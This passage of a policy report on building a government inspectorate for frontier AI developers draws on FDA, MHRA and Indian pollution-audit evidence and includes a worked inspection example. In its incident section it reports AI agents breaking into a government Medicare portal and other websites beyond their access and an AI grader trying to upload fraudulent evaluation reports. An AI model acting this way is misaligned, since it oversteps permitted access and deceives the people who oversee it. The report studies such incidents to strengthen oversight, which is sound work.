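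The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is the important one for an inspection regime. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads its release checklists and decision records, interviews staff in several departments, and confirms that the model being examined is the one customers are using. An AAL-2 auditor would have a good chance of noticing that staff were ignoring a written procedure, as they were at Novo Nordisk, while an AAL-1 auditor would probably miss it.

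Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to have done one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 with enough investment. AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, would involve several independent teams and unannounced visits, and is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

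The levels describe how sure an auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could reach an AAL-3 conclusion that a developer's safeguards are terrible. In practice, the authors expect published audits to be mostly favourable, since auditors would work with the company and let it fix problems before the report came out. That gets faults fixed sooner, but an inspectorate would still need a record of each fault to tell if the same one came back.

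The paper proposes that private firms do most of this work, because governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and because it would avoid concentrating power over AI oversight in one institution. Governments would set minimum standards, accredit auditors and punish negligent ones. The United States created a body to oversee financial auditors in a similar way, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, after the Enron scandal. The argument about expertise is serious, though several of the paper's authors work at organisations that assess frontier AI, including METR and Apollo Research, which would presumably be in demand under the scheme.

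Payment is the weakest part of the arrangement. Organisations that assess AI models now depend on philanthropy and developers' fees for income, and on a developer's goodwill for access to its next model. Financial auditors often treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence, but an AI auditor has so few possible clients that it could hardly keep each one below that share. Brundage and colleagues list alternatives, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. They don't choose among them because there is so little evidence. Some of the best evidence comes from Indian factories.

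### What happened when companies stopped choosing their auditors

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. Usually, the plant hires and pays a private firm, which measures its pollution on three visits a year and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. Even so, some auditors were evidently skipping measurements. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000.

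Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to test a different arrangement. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for the new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within about ten days. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of auditors earning 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

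Under the old rules, auditors made plants look cleaner than they were. For particulates, an air pollutant that damages health, they reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

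The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so better auditors do not explain the change. Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The regulator could cut off a plant's water or electricity, and had done so at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study.

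Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, whatever the repeat measurements showed. Auditors assigned at random but paid too little would still skip the work, and well-paid auditors whom nobody checked could still take bribes. The old three-year limit on using the same firm also suggests that rotation achieves little while the company chooses and pays its auditor.

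For AI, a regulator could collect a levy from developers, assign each one an auditor for a fixed fee, and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests on the same version of the model. In Europe the AI Office could do the repeat tests itself or appoint outside experts. Illinois could try this arrangement when its audits begin. Judging by the prices in Gujarat, firms that offer an AAL-2 audit for a small fraction of what the work costs are probably not doing the work.

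But AI inspection would lack some of what made the experiment work. A second team can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare them with a legal limit, but it is harder to check an auditor's opinion that a company's safety culture is adequate. Repeat checks would work best on facts, such as which version of a model staff tested and what score it got. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to draw from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time for specialist organisations assessing frontier AI, with perhaps 21 to 50 of them at METR. Choosing auditors at random would achieve little if only three firms were qualified and one had just finished a contract with the developer.

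For that reason, public inspectors should probably lead, with the power to enter and the duty to record findings, and bring in assigned auditors for technical work they cannot do themselves. If the pool of auditors grows, they could take on more of this work. Internal auditors would do the routine checks between inspections, and a small group of supervisors could follow anything that changes too quickly for a yearly visit, such as the security of the weights.

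### When inspectors get to know the company

Publicly funded inspectors can still miss problems. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, by Ball, Siemsen and Shah, examined whether the results of FDA inspections at medical device factories predicted later recalls. The study covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls at 2,244 plants over seven years, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. The results predicted recalls well on an investigator's first visit to a plant. After the same investigator's second visit, the risk of a recall was 21% higher, and after a third it was 57% higher.

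Siemsen suggests that plant managers relax once they know the investigator. The study was not an experiment, so the FDA might have sent the same investigators back to plants that were already in trouble. The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* gives some reassurance. A plant's previous grade did not predict whether it would get a familiar investigator. Plants with the highest-risk devices had more repeat visits, but the analysis controlled for device type. Repeat investigators were also about as likely as newcomers to give a plant the worst grade, so simple leniency does not seem to explain the result. The 57% figure deserves more caution than the 21%, because only 171 of the inspections were an investigator's third visit to a plant.

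The appendix also separates consecutive visits from returns after a gap. The risk was higher when an investigator inspected the same plant twice in a row. When somebody else had made the visit in between, the risk was lower, not higher, although only 423 inspections were of this kind. If an AI inspectorate barred inspectors from ever returning to a company, it would soon run out of eligible people who understand frontier AI. A rule against consecutive visits would require only two people able to lead inspections at each developer. INFORMS reports that either rule would have removed the problem at the device plants. By the paper's estimate, rotation would mean about 100 fewer recalls a year, a fall of 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel.

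The choice of inspector matters not only because of familiarity but also because some inspectors are more likely than others to find serious problems. *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, by Macher, Mayo and Nickerson, analysed 14,162 FDA inspections of drug factories by 783 investigators between 1990 and 2003. Some investigators were 30% more likely than the median investigator to find problems serious enough for official action, and others were 20% less likely. The analysis allowed for differences in what the factories made and why the FDA was visiting, and substantial variation remained when it also allowed for which investigators went to which factories. A developer's result could therefore depend partly on which inspector visited. Common rules for grading can reduce this problem but not remove it.

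Macher and colleagues traced some of the variation to training and to how often investigators had recently done inspections. Their figures cannot show whether the strict or the lenient investigators were right, but they suggest that an inspectorate can influence how its staff judge what they see by training them together and keeping them in practice. FDA investigators inspected about six factories a year on average. With only a handful of frontier developers to visit, AI inspectors could get out of practice unless they also inspected smaller AI companies or spent time with another inspectorate.

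### Finding and keeping inspectors

Rotation and training both depend on having enough inspectors, and the FDA often does not. *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that vacancies among drug investigators rose from 25 in November 2021 to 51 in June 2024. In the main pool of about 230 posts, the FDA hired 105 people in just under three years and lost 105. It carried out 1,065 drug inspections in the 2023 financial year, 36% fewer than in 2019, and officials blamed the shortage of investigators for part of the drop.

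New recruits could not immediately replace the people who left. The FDA aims to have new investigators inspecting American factories on their own within 18 months, and they typically need two to three years before they can inspect a foreign one alone. By May 2024, about 63% of investigators had joined within the previous five years, and the experienced ones were doing fewer inspections because they were also training the newcomers. An AI inspectorate that hired everyone at once would have no experienced staff to train them, so it should start small and borrow some of its first staff from medicines, aviation or banking regulators. They would know how to follow a paper trail and conduct an interview, and could learn about AI from specialists working beside them.

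This is also the best argument for sending inspectors in pairs. Historically, most FDA inspectors abroad worked alone, but the agency decided to send two, for safety, in a trial of unannounced inspections in India and China. An AI inspectorate could pair an experienced inspector with a technical specialist, and make sure that at least one of them had not been on the previous visit. The newcomer would be harder to win over, and a returning colleague would remember what the company had promised last time. Pairing takes more staff time per visit, but that is more manageable with a few developers than with the FDA's 4,700 factories.

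Frontier developers can pay specialists far more than an inspectorate can. In January 2024 the highest salary for a senior FDA drug investigator in the Washington region was $191,900, even on the agency's more generous pay scale. Wills hopes that public service and the power to make decisions will attract talented people anyway. The FDA's experience gives this some support. Of the investigators who left the main pool, 61% took other jobs within the FDA, and at least 42% of those who moved to its other centres did so for the same salary. FDA officials named travel as the biggest reason for leaving. Investigators spend between a quarter and three-quarters of their time away, and one took 41 hours to reach an inspection in China. An AI inspectorate could avoid much of this travel by opening an office in San Francisco, near OpenAI and Anthropic.

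Many of the people best able to inspect a frontier developer have worked for one, and may hold its shares or hope to go back. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, but they recognise that strict rules could leave too few experts. As a compromise, they would bar anyone with a direct stake in the company from leading an audit, but a recent employee could answer a narrow technical question for the team. Anyone involved who owned shares would have to disclose them. Public inspectors could work under the same rules. A long ban on returning to industry would deter good candidates, so a shorter one covering only the companies a person has inspected seems more realistic.

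Rotating inspectors between close rivals also puts company secrets at risk. An inspector who examines OpenAI one year and Anthropic the next will know secrets about each that the other would pay to learn. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting auditors see the most sensitive material only on the company's premises or on monitored devices, with penalties for leaks. Those precautions protect documents better than they protect what an inspector remembers. Developers will probably cite this risk to argue for keeping the same inspector every year, but the device-plant study is a good reason to refuse.

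## Choosing which developers and which processes to inspect

The FDA can inspect only a fraction of the drug factories it oversees in any one year. An AI inspectorate would cover far fewer companies, but each runs many safety processes, and a small team with a few days on site could not examine them all properly. The inspectorate would have to choose, and to justify its choice to a company that objected to a visit or to a public asking why nobody had looked at the process that failed.

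### How the FDA ranks drug factories

US law once required the FDA to inspect every American drug factory every two years. In 2005 the FDA began choosing which factories to inspect based on risk, and in 2012 Congress replaced the two-year rule with a "risk-based schedule" for factories at home and abroad. *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2023) describes the method used by CDER, the FDA's drug centre.

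To rank sites, the FDA starts with a catalogue of those that commercially make finished medicines, active ingredients or intermediate materials. Staff check the data for discrepancies before using it. The ranking excludes some sites, including those that make drugs only for clinical trials, which the FDA inspects when it thinks a visit is necessary.

Staff then run the model to give each site a risk score. Wan, in *CDER Site Selection Model*, sorts the risk factors into six groups:

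- **Compliance history:** what earlier inspections found.
- **Time since the last inspection:** including whether the site has ever had one.
- **Hazard signals:** recalls, manufacturers' own reports of defects, and reports of harm that may point to a quality problem.
- **Exposure:** how many patients the site's products reach.
- **Facility type:** a full manufacturer, for example, or a site that only packages.
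- **Inherent product risk:** whether the medicine must be sterile, how patients take it, and how small the gap is between a dose that works and a dose that harms.

The FDA also considers inspections by foreign regulators it trusts, and the compliance record of the country or region. Some factors rest on data, some on experts' judgement and some on both. The manual does not give the factors' weights.

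The FDA ranks sites by score and assigns inspectors to as many of the higher-risk sites as they have time for. It aims to inspect sites with equal scores equally often, whether they make a new brand-name drug or a generic.

The FDA handles some sites outside the ranking. It assigns an inspection to any site that has never had a routine one, whatever its score. It removes a site from the routine list if the last inspection ended in "official action indicated", its worst classification, and then decides when to return as part of its enforcement work. It also removes sites under an import alert, which lets officials stop their products at the border.

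Inspectors can ask to drop a site during the year, perhaps because the company says it no longer makes drugs for the American market. The office that runs the site-selection model must confirm the reason before removing the site. An AI inspectorate should likewise check a developer's claim that it has retired a model or closed a project.

### How the MHRA divides up its inspections

The MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report April 2018* names factors that the FDA's list leaves out: the complexity of a company's safety system and the size of the organisations involved, including contractors. Complexity matters because information can get lost each time one team passes it to another. Inspectors could estimate complexity at an AI developer by counting the teams and contractors that handle a test result before somebody acts on it.

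Complexity also made the MHRA's pharmacovigilance inspections longer between 2013 and 2018, and the agency completed fewer of them. The MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report April 2021* (2023) describes how it responded by dividing the programme into four narrower "arms". One checks whether a company can identify and report new risks, and another whether safety warnings reach patients and doctors. The third covers special safeguards for risky medicines, such as programmes to prevent pregnancy during treatment. The last examines whether safety studies follow their protocols. After the change, the MHRA carried out many more inspections and spent fewer days on each.

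The results for 2021–22 suggest why it helps to choose processes separately. Fourteen routine inspections in the first arm produced no critical findings, while four routine inspections of safety studies produced two. In one study, a site had not used a data-collection tool that the protocol required, and the company did not make this clear in its interim report to regulators. A general inspection of the company could easily have missed that. Tests of an AI model's dangerous abilities are similar to these studies because an inspector can compare what staff did with what the protocol required.

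The MHRA also makes for-cause inspections, sometimes without notice, after a tip from a whistleblower, another regulator or another MHRA department. In 2021–22 it made 18 routine inspections, nine in response to intelligence and five to check on earlier critical findings. The 14 triggered inspections produced four of the year's six critical findings, but routine inspections found more major problems per visit, about 2.7 compared with 1.6 for triggered ones. These numbers are small, and the triggered inspections had different scopes, but they are a reason to keep both kinds and to leave some staff free for unscheduled inspections.

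### What the factors would mean at an AI developer

Most of the FDA's factors have some equivalent at an AI developer.

| FDA factor | What an AI inspectorate could observe | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance history | Earlier findings, whether the company fixed them, and departures from its own framework | Good, once inspections have begun |
| Time since last inspection | When inspectors last examined the process | Good |
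| Hazard signals | Incident reports, tips from staff, discoveries by outside researchers, paused or withdrawn models | Good, but companies that report little look safer |
| Patient exposure | Number of users, number of agents running inside the company, and what those agents can reach | Partial |
| Inherent product risk | Results of dangerous-capability tests, agents' permissions, and whether safeguards are switched off | Partial |
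| Type of site | Whether the developer or a contractor runs the process | Partial |
| Foreign inspections | Evaluations by the EU's AI Office and, from 2028, Illinois's audits | Little to use yet |
| Record of the country or region | Nothing useful | None |

A country's inspection record helps the FDA choose which factories to inspect because the agency has inspected many factories there. If a country has only one or two frontier AI developers, its record adds no information beyond those developers' own records.

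An AI agent can do damage before its release, so a measure of exposure based only on customer numbers is misleading. The inspectorate should also count the internal agents that can reach the internet, hold passwords or change the company's own software.

Inherent risk is harder to score. The gap between a helpful and a harmful dose is roughly equivalent to the gap between a model's test results and the threshold at which the developer must add safeguards. But the developer runs those tests, and if they are poor, the model will look safe and the testing process will get a low risk score, even though it is the process that most needs inspecting. The score for testing should therefore depend on what the company's most advanced models might be able to do, rather than on the company's own results.

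### Ranking processes instead of companies

The FDA ranks factories to decide which ones to visit. An AI inspectorate could visit every frontier developer each year, so it should rank their processes instead.

A developer's safety framework provides a first draft of the catalogue. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on identifying and analysing risks, deciding whether they are acceptable, safety mitigations, incident response, security, model reporting and changes to the framework. Internal deployment, meaning use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, should have its own entry. The catalogue should also cover models still in training or testing, although the FDA's ranking leaves out sites that make drugs only for trials.

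Four processes probably deserve the most attention. Staff rely on dangerous-capability testing to decide which safeguards a model needs. Weak security can let a thief take the model's weights, and no one can recall them once they are stolen. Internal deployment gives powerful models access to real systems, sometimes without the safeguards that customers get. Incident handling determines how quickly people outside the company learn that something has gone wrong.

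### Incidents as triggers

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing reports of its models' misbehaviour under a new disclosure framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI typically took months to discover or disclose them.

Inspectors could use the details of an incident to decide which process to examine. On 6 October an AI model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. That is a reason to inspect testing, since staff may be relying on other results from the same grader. In June another model bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data, and the automated grader marked some of its responses as correct. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from accessing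 the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring. An inspector could check both claims against the company's logs.

An incident can also show that a process worked. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access to it. The testing process should get a higher risk score, but the internal deployment process deserves some credit because somebody noticed the problem and acted.

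Discoveries by outsiders should count for more than developers' own disclosures. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. OpenAI later introduced a disclosure framework, but Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that it is voluntary, so the company can still keep incidents to itself.

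The clearest trigger for inspecting how a developer handles incidents came from Australia. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

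Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and at least another 29 before it told the agency. An inspector would look for different causes for each delay. For the first, the inspector would examine how the company monitored agents in training and testing. For the second, the inspector would ask who had read the security team's record, who decided to notify Australia, and why they chose a public inbox. If a 15-day deadline like the FDA's had started on 12 August, the notice would have been due on 27 August.

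The breach itself did little damage. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications "minor". But OpenAI might have handled a more harmful breach just as slowly. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

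Australia plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Most of these examples come from OpenAI, partly because OpenAI published them. If an inspectorate counted published incidents, it would visit the most open company most often and encourage the others to publish less. It should instead rate an incident low if the company found and reported it promptly, and rate a serious incident high if the company reported it late or outsiders exposed it.

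### A worked example

Suppose an inspectorate in its third year covers five developers, A to E, with eight processes each, so it has 40 processes to choose from. It has staff for 15 routine inspections and keeps a separate reserve for incidents. At the MHRA's 2021–22 ratio, the reserve would need to cover about 12 more inspections.

In its first two years, the inspectorate examined 25 of the 40 processes at least once. If it guaranteed a visit to every unexamined process, as the FDA's rule does for sites that have never been inspected, the other 15 would fill every inspection slot this year. Ten of those 15 are model reporting and framework changes, where a failure is usually less dangerous. So the inspectorate gives unexamined processes extra points instead.

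Staff rate each candidate from 0 to 3 on five factors and multiply each rating by a weight:

- **Severity (weight 3):** how much harm could follow if the process failed.
- **Signals (weight 3):** 1 for an incident the company reported promptly, 2 for a credible tip, and 3 for a serious incident that it reported late or that outsiders exposed.
- **Reach (weight 2):** how capable the developer's models are and how much they can affect.
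- **Compliance history (weight 1):** how serious earlier findings were.
- **Time (weight 1):** 1 if inspectors examined the process last year, 2 if they did so the year before, and 3 if they never have.

Developer A's internal deployment scores 27 out of a possible 30. It gets 9 points for severity, 6 for reach, 2 for earlier findings and 1 for last year's inspection. It gets another 9 for signals because one of A's agents broke into an outside website and A didn't tell the owner until months later. The late notice also raises A's score for incident handling. An employee's tip about weak access controls puts security at E high on the list, even though E is the smallest developer.

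The table shows all 40 scores. The 12 highest are in bold, and each number in brackets is the rating for severity or reach.

| Process | A (3) | B (3) | C (2) | D (2) | E (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability testing (3) | **18** | **19** | **17** | 16 | 14 |
| Security of weights (3) | **17** | **23** | 15 | **17** | **20** |
| Internal deployment (3) | **27** | **17** | **17** | 15 | 13 |
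| Incident handling (2) | **24** | 14 | 11 | 11, drawn | 9 |
| Release decisions (2) | 13 | 13 | 11 | **19** | 11 |
| Safeguards after release (2) | 13 | 13 | 16 | 13 | 11, drawn |
| Model reporting (1) | 12 | 12, drawn | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Framework changes (1) | 12 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 8 |

The ranking fills 12 places, with four at A, three at B, two each at C and D, and one at E. The inspectorate then draws three more at random from the remaining 28. In this example, it draws incident handling at D, safeguards at E and model reporting at B.

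A process with a critical finding still open would move from this list to enforcement follow-up, as it would at the FDA. A's break-in would probably justify an immediate for-cause inspection. If that inspection fully covered internal deployment, one of the three candidates on 16 points could take the freed place on the list.

The weights are a matter of judgement, and changing them can change the list. Doubling the weight on time would replace security at A and internal deployment at B with safeguards and framework changes at C. Reducing the weight on signals from three to two would leave the same 12 candidates on the list. An inspectorate should try such changes before finalising the list, and examine most closely the candidates that move in and out.

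### What the random places buy

If the inspectorate filled all 15 places by rank, developers could learn to predict where inspectors would go. Each developer knows its own incidents and inspection history, and could guess the rest. In the example, model reporting could never reach the top 12 on severity, reach and time alone, so a company with no known problems there could neglect it with little risk of a visit.

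With three random places, each of the 28 lower-ranked processes has about a one in nine chance of being inspected that year. If the odds stayed the same, the chance of at least one inspection over three years would be about 29%. That is a modest deterrent, and its strength depends on what happens to a company when inspectors find something. But any of these processes could be inspected, and the draw has a 75% chance of including at least one of the ten that cover model reporting or framework changes.

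Random inspections also let the inspectorate check its scoring. Inspectors find problems where they look, and those findings raise the score for compliance history, so inspectors return to the same place. A process can keep a low score because nobody has examined it. If random inspections turned up serious problems as often as ranked ones, the inspectorate would have reason to doubt its weights. To keep the comparison fair, it should not tell inspectors which visits were chosen at random, or they might look less carefully.

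The check would take years to produce much evidence. The FDA can test statistically which factors go with bad outcomes because it has records from thousands of factories, and Johnson, Levine and Toffel could simulate better targeting of US workplace inspections because they had a similarly large number of records. Three random inspections a year would give an AI inspectorate only 15 results after five years. Until it had many more, it would learn more by taking each serious problem found in a random inspection and asking why the process had scored so low.

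If the inspectorate had filled all 15 places by rank instead of drawing three at random, it would also have examined dangerous-capability testing at D, and safeguards and framework changes at C. If D's tests then failed, the random draw would be hard to defend in public. The inspectorate should therefore publish the size of the random share in advance and make the draw only after fixing the ranked list, so that nobody can steer the draw towards or away from a particular company.

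## Carrying out the visit

Once an inspectorate has chosen which processes to examine, its inspectors have a few days to find out whether staff do what the company says they do. FDA factory inspections usually last three to seven days, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. Medicines inspectors work in a fairly standard order, and an AI inspectorate could copy most of it.

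### From notice to written report

Inspectors announce many visits in advance. Sweeney (2025), in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, explains that the agency announces certain inspections so that the right records and people will be available. The company can then send its written procedures before the visit, and inspectors can spend their time on site checking whether staff follow them. The GAO found that the FDA had requested records from about 50 factories before planned inspections so that investigators would know where to concentrate.

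Requests for records need to be precise. All six industry groups that the GAO interviewed said companies had struggled to understand what the FDA wanted when it requested records remotely, and three said companies might send many documents in the hope that some would suffice. Some investigators then had trouble getting through them. In January 2024 the FDA promised in revised draft guidance to describe clearly the records it wants and explain why it wants them. An AI inspectorate should likewise ask for the logs of one named test rather than "all evaluation logs", which would be more than it could read.

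On the first morning, the lead inspector explains the scope of the visit and asks who is responsible for what. At American sites, FDA investigators also hand over a formal notice of inspection. Inspectors then walk through the areas where people do the work and ask them what they are doing. After that, they alternate between interviewing staff and reading records, since an answer often leads to a document and the document raises another question.

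Inspectors usually tell the company about problems at the end of each day. Staff can then correct a misunderstanding or produce a missing document while the inspectors are still on site. But they could also create a missing document overnight, so inspectors should note when they asked for each document and check when it was created.

At the closing meeting, the inspectors present their findings. FDA investigators may leave a Form 483, which lists conditions that in their judgement may break the law. A fuller written report comes later.

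### Following one case through the records

The main technique is tracing. An inspector picks one case and follows it through every record that staff should have made, from the first report to the final decision, checking who did what, when, and with what information.

The MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* for 2019–20 describes an inspection of one site in a drug safety study, where patients' health records contained adverse events that staff had not copied onto the study's adverse events page. The study's rules required someone to judge whether each event was serious and whether the drug had caused it before deciding whether to count it, but the inspectors found no evidence that anyone had done so. No record showed who had decided that the patients were eligible for the study. The MHRA concluded that nobody could be sure the site's data would contribute meaningfully to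 the study.

The inspectors could find the missing events because they started from patients' records. If they had started from the study's data and checked each entry against its source, every entry might have matched, and they would have missed the omitted events.

Some problems appear only when inspectors start with the records and look for the physical evidence behind them. Chemjobber (2019), a chemistry blog, reproduces part of the journalist Katherine Eban's account of FDA inspections in India. At one plant, an investigator found perfect paperwork for the tests that showed the plant was sterile, but when he looked for the samples behind the results, most of them didn't exist.

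Inspectors tracing a decision should also check whether it was carried out. In three of the MHRA's inspections that year, companies had approval for patient leaflets with new safety information but were still releasing packs with the old leaflet after the six-month limit. An AI developer could likewise approve a safeguard and never switch it on for some of its users.

### Five days at an AI developer

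Suppose four inspectors, two of them technical specialists, visit developer B from the earlier worked example. They will inspect four processes: dangerous-capability testing, security of weights and internal deployment, which were chosen by the ranking, and model reporting, which was drawn at random. Three weeks ahead, B learns which week the inspectors will come and which processes they will inspect, but not which records they will want. That same day, B must hand over its list of incident tickets, the list of accounts that can access its models' weights, and its current monitoring settings.

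The inspectors plan to trace one published safety claim back to the evidence for it, and to sample records from the other processes.

| Step | What inspectors request | A good record | What a gap suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published claim | The document that the claim rests on | A named test, with its date, score and threshold | The writers used a draft, or relied on memory |
| Evaluation report | The report, its drafts, and the test protocol | Methods that match the protocol, with reasons for any departure | Staff changed the method after seeing results |
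| Raw logs | Every run of the test, including abandoned ones | Scores that an outsider can recalculate | Selective reporting or careless storage |
| Model version | Digital fingerprints of the tested and released models | A match, or a tested explanation of the difference | The test was of a different model |
| Sign-off | The approval, and everything the approver received | A named person who had the full results before release | The approval was a formality |
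| Dissent | Messages and comments about the test | An objection, and a reasoned reply that the approver saw | Staff are afraid to object, or managers ignore them |
| Incident tickets | The complete numbered list, from which inspectors choose | Who noticed, when, what they decided, and why they closed the ticket | Deleted tickets, or staff closing them to clear a backlog |
| Access to weights | Accounts with access on a past date, and logs of their use | One person or AI agent per account, with a reason and an end date | Nobody reviews access, and a theft could go unnoticed |
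| Changes to monitoring | All changes in six months, with the old and new settings | A reason, an outside approver, and an estimate of what the change will miss | Somebody turned off alerts because they were a nuisance |
| Interviews | Time with staff whom the inspectors choose, without managers | Accounts that agree with the records but differ in their wording | Identical phrases suggest coaching; contradictions suggest that the procedure exists only on paper |

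On Monday B asks to postpone the visit because it plans to release a model the following week. The inspectors refuse, since staff are most likely to skip steps just before a release, but they agree to limit interviews to half an hour and to send requests through one coordinator. Two inspectors then ask an on-call engineer to show them how an alert about an internal AI agent reaches a person. They learn more from the engineer's screen than from B's diagram of the process, because the screen shows how many alerts nobody has opened.

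The other two choose a claim from B's public report on its newest model, that the model scored 34% on a test of troubleshooting dangerous laboratory work. B's safety framework requires stronger safeguards at 40%. By evening they have read the evaluation report and the protocol, and both look fine.

On Tuesday a specialist recalculates the score from the raw logs. The model solved 85 of the 250 tasks, which matches the reported 34%. But 40 of the other tasks had ended because a software tool timed out, and staff had counted them as failures. Without those 40, the score is 85 out of 210, or 40.5%. B's protocol requires staff to repeat any task that fails for a technical reason, but they had not repeated these.

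The version check goes better. A model's digital fingerprint is a short code computed from its files, and it changes if the files change. The fingerprints of the tested and released models differ because B trained the model a little more after the test. A signed note records this, and also that staff repeated 50 tasks on the final version with similar results. Fifty tasks could miss a modest change, but the inspectors can see who made the decision and why.

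B objects to outsiders seeing the test tasks, which are trade secrets and could help somebody make a weapon. For this check, the inspectors need only the number of each task, its result and the reason it ended. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive material on the company's premises, showing some of it to only part of the audit team under a strict nondisclosure agreement, and using AI to summarise or analyse what a company cannot share directly. Inspectors should be wary of summaries written by the company's own model, so they should choose the tool themselves and check some of its output against the originals. They can keep secrets out of their notebooks by recording file numbers and leaving a sealed copy of the files at B.

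On Wednesday the inspectors examine the decision to release. The executive who approved it had received a two-page memo that gave the score as 34% and left out the time-outs. An inspector watches while an employee of B searches staff messages for the name of the test. They find that an evaluator had written two days before the approval that the 40 tasks needed repeating, and that nobody had replied.

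Some of the messages went to B's lawyers, and B claims legal privilege, the right to keep legal advice confidential. The inspectors should respect that claim for messages that request or give legal advice. But privilege does not normally protect the underlying facts, so B cannot hide a test result by copying in a lawyer. B can list each message it withholds, with the date, sender, recipients and reason, and a lawyer from outside the inspection team can settle disputes. The rules vary by place. The EU's Court of Justice has refused to protect advice from in-house lawyers in competition investigations, whereas American courts generally protect it.

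The inspectors want to interview the evaluator without her manager. If they saw only her, the manager would know who had talked, so they interview eight members of the team for half an hour each, including some they have few questions for. The evaluator tells them her manager said there was no time to repeat the tasks.

At that evening's feedback, B's head of testing argues that the tasks that timed out were the hardest, so repeating them would have made little difference. He may be right, but the model would have reached the threshold if it had solved 15 of the 40. The inspectors therefore ask B to rerun all 40 on the version it originally tested, with their specialist watching.

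On Thursday, the inspectors draw a random sample of 30 from B's 400 incident tickets from the past six months. The sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mishandled ticket if staff had mishandled one in ten, but a little under half if they had mishandled one in fifty. The inspectors therefore add ten tickets that look riskier, such as ones that staff closed within minutes. They also pick some alerts from the monitoring system and look for the tickets that should have followed, in case the list of tickets is incomplete.

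They then compare the current list of accounts with access to the weights with the one B handed over three weeks earlier. B has removed nine accounts since then, including two that belonged to people who left in the spring. B was right to remove those two, but it apparently did so only when it knew inspectors were coming. The inspectors ask for the results of earlier access reviews to find out whether B had done any.

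The inspectors review the changes to monitoring and find that an engineer made one alert less sensitive because it kept going off when internal agents used passwords legitimately. The record includes his reason, but nobody had estimated how many real problems the new setting would miss.

On Friday the inspectors finish their interviews and hold the closing meeting, where they go through each provisional finding and the records that support it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. For example, B could show that only 38 tasks had timed out, but it could not bargain over whether the inspectors included the finding.

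The written report should also explain how long each conclusion will hold. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and that the conclusion lapse when those conditions no longer apply. The conclusion about B's score, for example, would lapse when B replaced the model.

### Whether to announce the visit

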